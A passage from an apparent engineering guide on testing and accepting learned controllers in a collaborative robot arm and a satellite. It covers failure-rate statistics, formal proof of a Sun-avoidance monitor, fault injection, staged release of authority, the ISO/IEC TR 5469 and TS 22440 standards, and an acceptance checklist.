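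The draft's largest gap is that it does not address what the machine's user does. At the plant that Triton attacked, someone had left a key in the wrong position and connected a network that should have been separate. A manufacturer can meet every requirement in the draft and still sell a robot to a factory that makes the same mistakes. The manual can warn against them, but the alarm that Canada recommended, or a switch that returns to its locked position when the technician lets go of the key, is more likely to work.

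## Testing the constraint and accepting the machine

Before a robot or satellite enters service, someone has to sign a document accepting it. That person usually did not design the limits and cannot repeat all the work behind them, so they need to know how much each kind of evidence proves.

### What a failure-free run proves

The obvious test is to run the machine and wait for a dangerous failure. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. So if a machine runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its dangerous failure rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95 per cent confidence.

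A year (8,760 hours) without a dangerous failure is weak evidence for a single machine. For machine D, it would show only that the failure rate is below one in 2,920 hours, which still allows a failure every four months. Showing a rate below one in ten million hours, the threshold for performance level e, takes 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is about 3,400 years for one machine or 3.4 years for a thousand. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to 47 million hours.

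Operating time from a thousand machines can be pooled as evidence of safety only if the machines are alike and someone notices every dangerous failure. A failed interlock, for example, looks normal until somebody opens the gate. Each new version of a learned model also restarts the count of operating time for that model.

Engineers can test the claim much faster by dividing it in two. Suppose machine D's camera may enter the forbidden zone around the Sun at most once in a million turns. Testing this directly would take 3 million turns, or about 400 years at 20 a day. But if the network completes 300 varied turns in flight without reaching the limit, it probably reaches it in fewer than 1 turn in 100. If the monitor then passes 30,000 ground tests, it probably fails less than once in 10,000 times. Together, these results put the violation rate below one in a million turns, with about 90 per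 cent confidence. The flight turns take 15 days, and the ground tests take a week at 20 seconds each. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which they are not if one blinded sensor causes both.

The monitor is also small enough to check without statistics. If it reads the angle in tenths of a degree and the turn rate in hundredths of a degree per second, up to 2 degrees per second in either direction, it has about 720,000 possible input combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. The number of possible images from a small greyscale camera has about 740,000 digits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends applying formal proof to small components and interfaces. It adds that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole machine behaves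 safely.

### Reviewing the hazard list

As the Warsaw landing showed, a limit can work exactly as specified and still be wrong, so reviewers should check the hazard list first. They should trace each hazard to a measured quantity, a limit, a safe state and a test. For machine B, they might find that the list includes a trapped hand, a force limit and a brake release, but no test of whether someone can reach the release with one hand pinned. At least one reviewer should come from outside the design team, and another should work with such machines every day.

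The review should put each limit into a sentence that an engineer can test, such as "When a person is within 1.45 metres, the brakes act within 0.1 seconds".

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a written rule helps a reviewer find bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 programs containing 21 known bugs. When the model tried to argue informally that each program was correct, it found 8 of the bugs from the source code alone and all 21 when researchers also supplied the rule the program was supposed to follow. Ordinary code review found 11 bugs without the rule and 20 with it. Part of the gain came from a hint, because the researchers supplied the specific rule that each bug broke. But a small monitor has few rules, so a reviewer can check the code against all of them.

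### Proving the monitor's logic

A formal proof shows that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. The core of such a proof for machine D is short if we leave out the two-second delay. Let θ be the camera's angle from the Sun, ω the rate at which it is turning towards the Sun, and *a* the braking rate, 0.05 degrees per second squared. The craft needs ω²/(2a) degrees to stop. The monitor has to keep this condition true:

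θ − ω²/(2a) ≥ 45

The proof has three steps:

1. The condition is true at the start, because the monitor checks it before handing control to the network.
2. If the network's next command would keep the condition true throughout the next second, the monitor lets the command through.
3. Otherwise the monitor brakes. During braking, the angle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the left side of the condition stays the same.

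The condition therefore never becomes false, and the angle never falls below 45 degrees. For example, at an angle of 47.5 degrees and a speed of 0.5 degrees per second, the stopping distance is 2.5 degrees. After one second of braking, the angle is 47.025 degrees and the stopping distance is 2.025 degrees.

The proof holds for any network, but it depends on assumptions about the satellite. If a worn wheel halves the braking, the craft stops at 42.5 degrees, even though the proof's logic is still correct. If the Sun sensor reads 3 degrees too high, the true angle can fall to 42 degrees. The proof does not cover sunlight reflected from another part of the craft. Whoever accepts the satellite should therefore ask for a list of the proof's assumptions, with a measurement to support each one.

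The program on the chip may also differ from the one in the proof. Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves cryptographically that a particular language model wrote a particular reply, exists as a paper, a formally proved protocol and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that all three match, so someone has to compare the formal statements with their intended meaning by hand.

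Proofs used to take too much work for most products. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source software libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library. Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs, which a separate program, Rocq, checked. The work also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input.

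These proofs apply to compiled machine code, which removes one of the gaps between a proof and the running program. But they show only that programs will not crash under stated conditions, which is much simpler to prove than that a satellite will stop at the right angle. They also cover only single-threaded programs for one family of processors in a modelled Linux environment. The results are good evidence that proof is getting easier, but the designers of machine D would still have to write the rule about the Sun and model the wheels.

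People still have to read the rule itself, but it matters little that an AI wrote the proofs, because Rocq rejects any that are invalid. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected this division of work between AI and checker. He argued in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's mistakes do no harm when a small, verified checker forces it to try again.

### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults in the machine and check that it reaches its safe state. On machine B, they could cut each scanner wire, freeze the learned model, repeat an old distance reading or stop the motors from braking. On machine D, they could flip a bit in the stored limit, blind the Sun sensor or delay the network's output. They should write down the expected response before each test, because otherwise almost any stop can look like a success.

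Combinations of faults quickly become too numerous to test on real hardware. Forty possible faults make 780 pairs, and testing each pair in six operating modes takes 4,680 tests. A simulator can run these overnight, leaving the hardware for single faults and the most dangerous pairs. If engineers choose 300 faults at random from a list of possible kinds and the machine handles all of them, it probably mishandles fewer than 1 per cent of faults of those kinds. The result does not cover kinds of fault missing from the list.

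Fault injection is especially important for protections that rarely act, such as the shutdown in LeLaR's Safety Cage, which the network never triggered.

### From simulation to orbit

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real parts of a machine to a simulation of the rest. The simulation has to respond to commands, so that when the real processor commands a turn, the simulated satellite turns and the next sensor reading changes. If engineers only replay recorded readings, a bad command doesn't affect the readings that follow.

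The October 2026 framework by Hobbs and colleagues shows how such tests can build up to a flight. Their network, which had to keep a sensor 45 degrees from the Sun, went through these stages:

1. A simple simulation based on textbook physics, with thousands of tests, including searches for situations in which the network fails.
2. A more detailed simulation of the actual satellite.
3. Ten tests with the network on the spacecraft's type of processor, connected to that simulation.
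4. Eight tests that added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board.
5. The flight itself.

Tests on the processor found an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. These later stages are useful mainly for finding such mistakes, since eight successes in eight tests would still be compatible with a failure probability of 31 per cent.

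The ground tests and the flight agreed closely, but the team ran the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The agreement is evidence that the simulators represent the satellite well. It is weaker evidence that they could have predicted the flight, and Hobbs and colleagues consider exact prediction nearly impossible.

The watchdog, a statistical model that uses activity inside the network to estimate how well it will perform, also gave an encouraging result during the flight. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, some 350 seconds before the network stopped pointing accurately in order to avoid the Sun. Almost six minutes' warning could give a backup controller ample time to respond. But this was a single event, so it provides little evidence about false alarms, and the watchdog predicted a loss of accuracy rather than a violation of the Sun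 limit.

Hobbs and colleagues had not yet injected faults into the hardware tests or published their guardrail results. Someone could reasonably approve the network for supervised trials on this evidence, but they would need to see machine D's fixed limit act in tests before approving it.

### Releasing authority in stages

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which people need wide testing before they can trust a system, but don't trust it enough to allow that testing. Giving the controller authority in stages is a way to close this gap, because each stage limits the harm a mistake can do.

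A controller can start in shadow operation, as the safeguards on the AFRL flight did, with a person or a conventional program doing the work. For machine B, this would show how often the model proposes a movement that the safety controller would have stopped, but not what would have happened if the machine had carried out the model's movements.

The next step is to give the machine limited authority. Machine B could start at 0.25 metres per second with nobody within reach. At that speed, the arm has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 metres per second. Trained staff could then work beside it at the bench before the factory raises the speed. Machine D's network could first steer for a few minutes while a ground station is in view, then for one orbit, and later for a day.

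Engineers should set the conditions for moving up a stage beforehand, for example 300 hours without an unexplained stop, which puts the rate of such stops below about one per 100 hours. They should also deliberately trigger each limit during the early stages, since a controller that works well may never reach it. The monitor stays on at full authority, and the machine should go back a stage after an unexplained event.

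### When the safety function is learned

All this is harder if the safety function itself is a neural network, such as one that stops machine B when its camera sees a person. A proof needs a precise specification, and no one can write one that defines a person in terms of pixels. The training images take its place, so the network may fail to recognise what they leave out.

The alternative is statistical testing, which has the same 3/T problem. Suppose the network is allowed to miss at most one person per million hours, and someone approaches the arm ten times an hour. That allows one miss in ten million approaches, so testers would need 30 million approaches without a miss. At ten seconds each, that would take nine and a half years of continuous testing.

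An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 images, but they are not independent tests. If the network misses a technician in dark overalls against a dark wall, it will probably miss them in the next frame too. Averages can also hide a dangerous weakness. If the network misses 10 people in 10,000 approaches, its miss rate is 0.1 per cent. But if all 10 were among the 50 kneeling people, it misses one kneeling person in five.

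A monitor can catch some of these failures. Learned components in cars can fail without producing an error message. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor that triggers a safe state when it detects such a failure. The paper argues that this gives manufacturers a path to certification under the car industry's safety standards. However, a monitor needs some sign that something is wrong, and an image in which the network has overlooked a person may look ordinary.

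The network's own confidence is not an adequate check. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, point out that a model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions and that its confidence has all the same blind spots as the model. They work for a company that builds systems with separate checks, but the argument does not depend on their product.

For machine B, it is usually better to keep a conventional scanner as the safety function and add the camera as extra protection. The camera can then slow the arm for a hand that the scanner would detect late, and nobody's safety depends on the camera alone. If a task makes this impossible, the manufacturer needs the evidence described below and, in the European Union, an assessment by a notified body.

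### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The report notes that some existing safety standards forbid AI outright, and it sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety. The examples for machine B are illustrative.

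| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A camera network that stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | A network that reports a dirty scanner lens |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development; B1 if the resulting function can make decisions automatically, B2 if not | A model that helps to write the safety program |
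| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The picking model, which affects how often the scanner has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate program that counts full trays |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but additional methods can fill the gap. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient, so the report offers no way to use it except at level D. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. Whoever approves a camera that uses a learned model therefore needs a convincing argument that the model belongs in Class II.

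The example classification allows learning during operation only at level D. Machine B's picking model probably belongs at level C, so under this scheme its maker would have to freeze it before delivery. That is stricter than the Machinery Regulation, which bans only hazardous learned changes.

For test data, TR 5469 gives four criteria. Applied to the camera, they are:

1. Every dangerous situation on the hazard list appears in the data, such as a technician kneeling beside the bench.
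2. The data covers the reasonable variations of each situation, including clothing, lighting and posture.
3. There is enough data, and it is diverse enough, to cover the conditions the camera will meet.
4. Small changes that a person would ignore, such as a new shadow, do not change the result.

The target failure rate and required confidence should determine the size of the test set, as in the calculation above. Simulated images can help only if the manufacturer shows that simulator results match real-world results.

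These criteria are useful but do not determine how much evidence is enough. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a comment on the technical report, calls the verification of learned components in safety-critical systems an open question.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general functional safety standards do not fully cover systems that use AI. The specification has three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples. It appears to still be in draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the requirements part as a project, DIN lists the guidance part the same way, and the comment period on the draft examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial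 intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) still describes TR 5469 as current. A manufacturer can use TR 5469 to organise the evidence, but should be wary of any supplier who already advertises compliance with TS 22440.

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), before a committee meeting in October 2025. He mentions managing requirements, tracking versions and solid proof that the concept is valid. He also expects that engineers, who now have to defend using AI for safety, may one day have to defend leaving it out. That day will come sooner for functions such as recognising a hand, where a conventional sensor may not match AI.

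### Periodic tests

A safety function can fail long before anyone needs it. Suppose machine D's thruster cut-off timer fails once per million hours on average. If nobody tests it for 15 years, the chance that it has failed by the end is about 12 per cent. For a device with failure rate λ and time τ between tests, the average chance that it is out of order is about λτ/2, so monthly tests reduce the timer's average chance to about 0.04 per cent.

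This assumes that the test detects every kind of failure. If it misses one failure in ten, the chance that an undetected failure is present keeps growing and reaches 1.3 per cent after 15 years. Running the same test more often would not reduce that chance, so the engineers would need a different test.

A good test exercises the whole chain from sensor to actuator without creating the hazard. Machine D's operators could temporarily raise the Sun limit from 48.5 to 70 degrees and command a slow turn towards the Sun. The craft should start responding at 70 degrees and stop at about 66.5, more than 20 degrees outside the forbidden zone. The operators must then restore the limit and read it back, because leaving the test setting in place would needlessly restrict the satellite.

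On machine B, staff can push a test object into the scanner's field every day and measure the stopping time at regular intervals. If worn brakes take 0.1 seconds longer to stop the arm, the protective distance has to grow by almost 24 centimetres, more than the 20-centimetre allowance in the original calculation.

### Updates and records

An update cancels some of the evidence behind an approval, but seldom all of it.

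| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New learned model on machine B | Proof and fault tests of the separate safety controller | Shadow operation and limited authority |
| Heavier gripper on machine B | Proof of the logic | Stopping time, distance and force |
| New compiler for machine D's monitor | Proof about the source code | Tests of the compiled program, including fault injection |
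| Worn wheel on machine D | Proof of the general rule | Braking rate and the limit based on it |

The compiler, which translates source code into machine code, is easy to forget, but a faulty one can introduce an error into a correct program. Sjoerd van der Zwaan of Solid Sands argues that manufacturers can no longer approve their tools once and then freeze them, because security updates keep coming. His company sells compiler tests and would profit from more testing, but repeating the tests automatically after each change is a sensible precaution.

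Hobbs and colleagues say there are no established steps for re-approving a network that keeps training in orbit. Until there are, machine D's operators should train new versions on the ground and put each one through the stages again.

Operators can use the records to check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. If machine D's network was supposed to reach its limit in at most 1 turn in 100, they should expect no more than about three interventions in 300 turns. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so the operators should then withdraw the network and find the cause. The conditions may have changed rather than the network. For example, a camera system trained on images of people in summer clothes may do worse when people start wearing winter jackets.

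To catch near misses, Machine B should record the smallest gap between the arm and a person at every stop. If that gap shrinks from 30 centimetres to 10 over a few months, the factory can repair the brakes before anyone gets hurt. TR 5469 also recommends adding reported incidents to the test scenarios, so that the next version has to handle them.

### Acceptance checklist for machines B and D

Grosvenor and colleagues find five common requirements in guidance from nuclear power, aviation and space: a validated reference that determines the final decision, an independent check on every consequential action, a plan for unfamiliar inputs, a person who can override the machine, and documentation throughout the machine's life. The checklist applies these requirements and the methods above to the two machines with learned controllers. If an answer is missing, the person signing can refuse approval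 or restrict it, for example to low speed or to periods of radio contact.

| Question | Machine B: learned arm near people | Machine D: satellite steered by a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Does every hazard have a limit or another measure, a safe state and a test? | Include a trapped hand, a person behind a crate and sharp objects in the bin | Include sweeping past the Sun, a stuck thruster and lost contact |
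| Is there a proof or exhaustive check of the limit's logic? | The arm stops or slows whenever a person is too close for its speed | The camera stays at least 45 degrees from the Sun |
| Do measurements support the assumptions? | Longest of ten stopping times, with the heaviest part | Response delay, braking rate and Sun sensor error |
| Did each injected fault lead to the safe state? | Cut wire, frozen reading, frozen model, failed braking | Corrupted limit, blinded sensor, late command, low battery |
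| Is the check independent of the learned model? | Separate safety controller and conventional scanner | Separate processor, Sun sensor and rule-based controller |
| Has the limit acted on the real machine? | Yes, at low speed with a test object | Yes, at a temporary limit of 70 degrees |
| What happens in unfamiliar conditions? | The arm slows or stops if the scanner's data is missing or implausible | The rule-based controller takes over |
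| Who can intervene? | Anyone at the bench, with an emergency stop and a brake release | Operators, by authenticated command, even in safe mode |
| If a safety function is learned, what supports it? | Test results for each dangerous situation, and a notified body's assessment in the EU | Keep the Sun limit conventional |
| Which tests continue in service? | Daily scanner test, regular brake and stopping-time tests | Regular tests of the Sun limit, timers and backup controller |
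| What suspends the approval? | A new model, gripper or layout, or a shrinking gap at stops | A new network, a worn wheel, or more interventions than expected |
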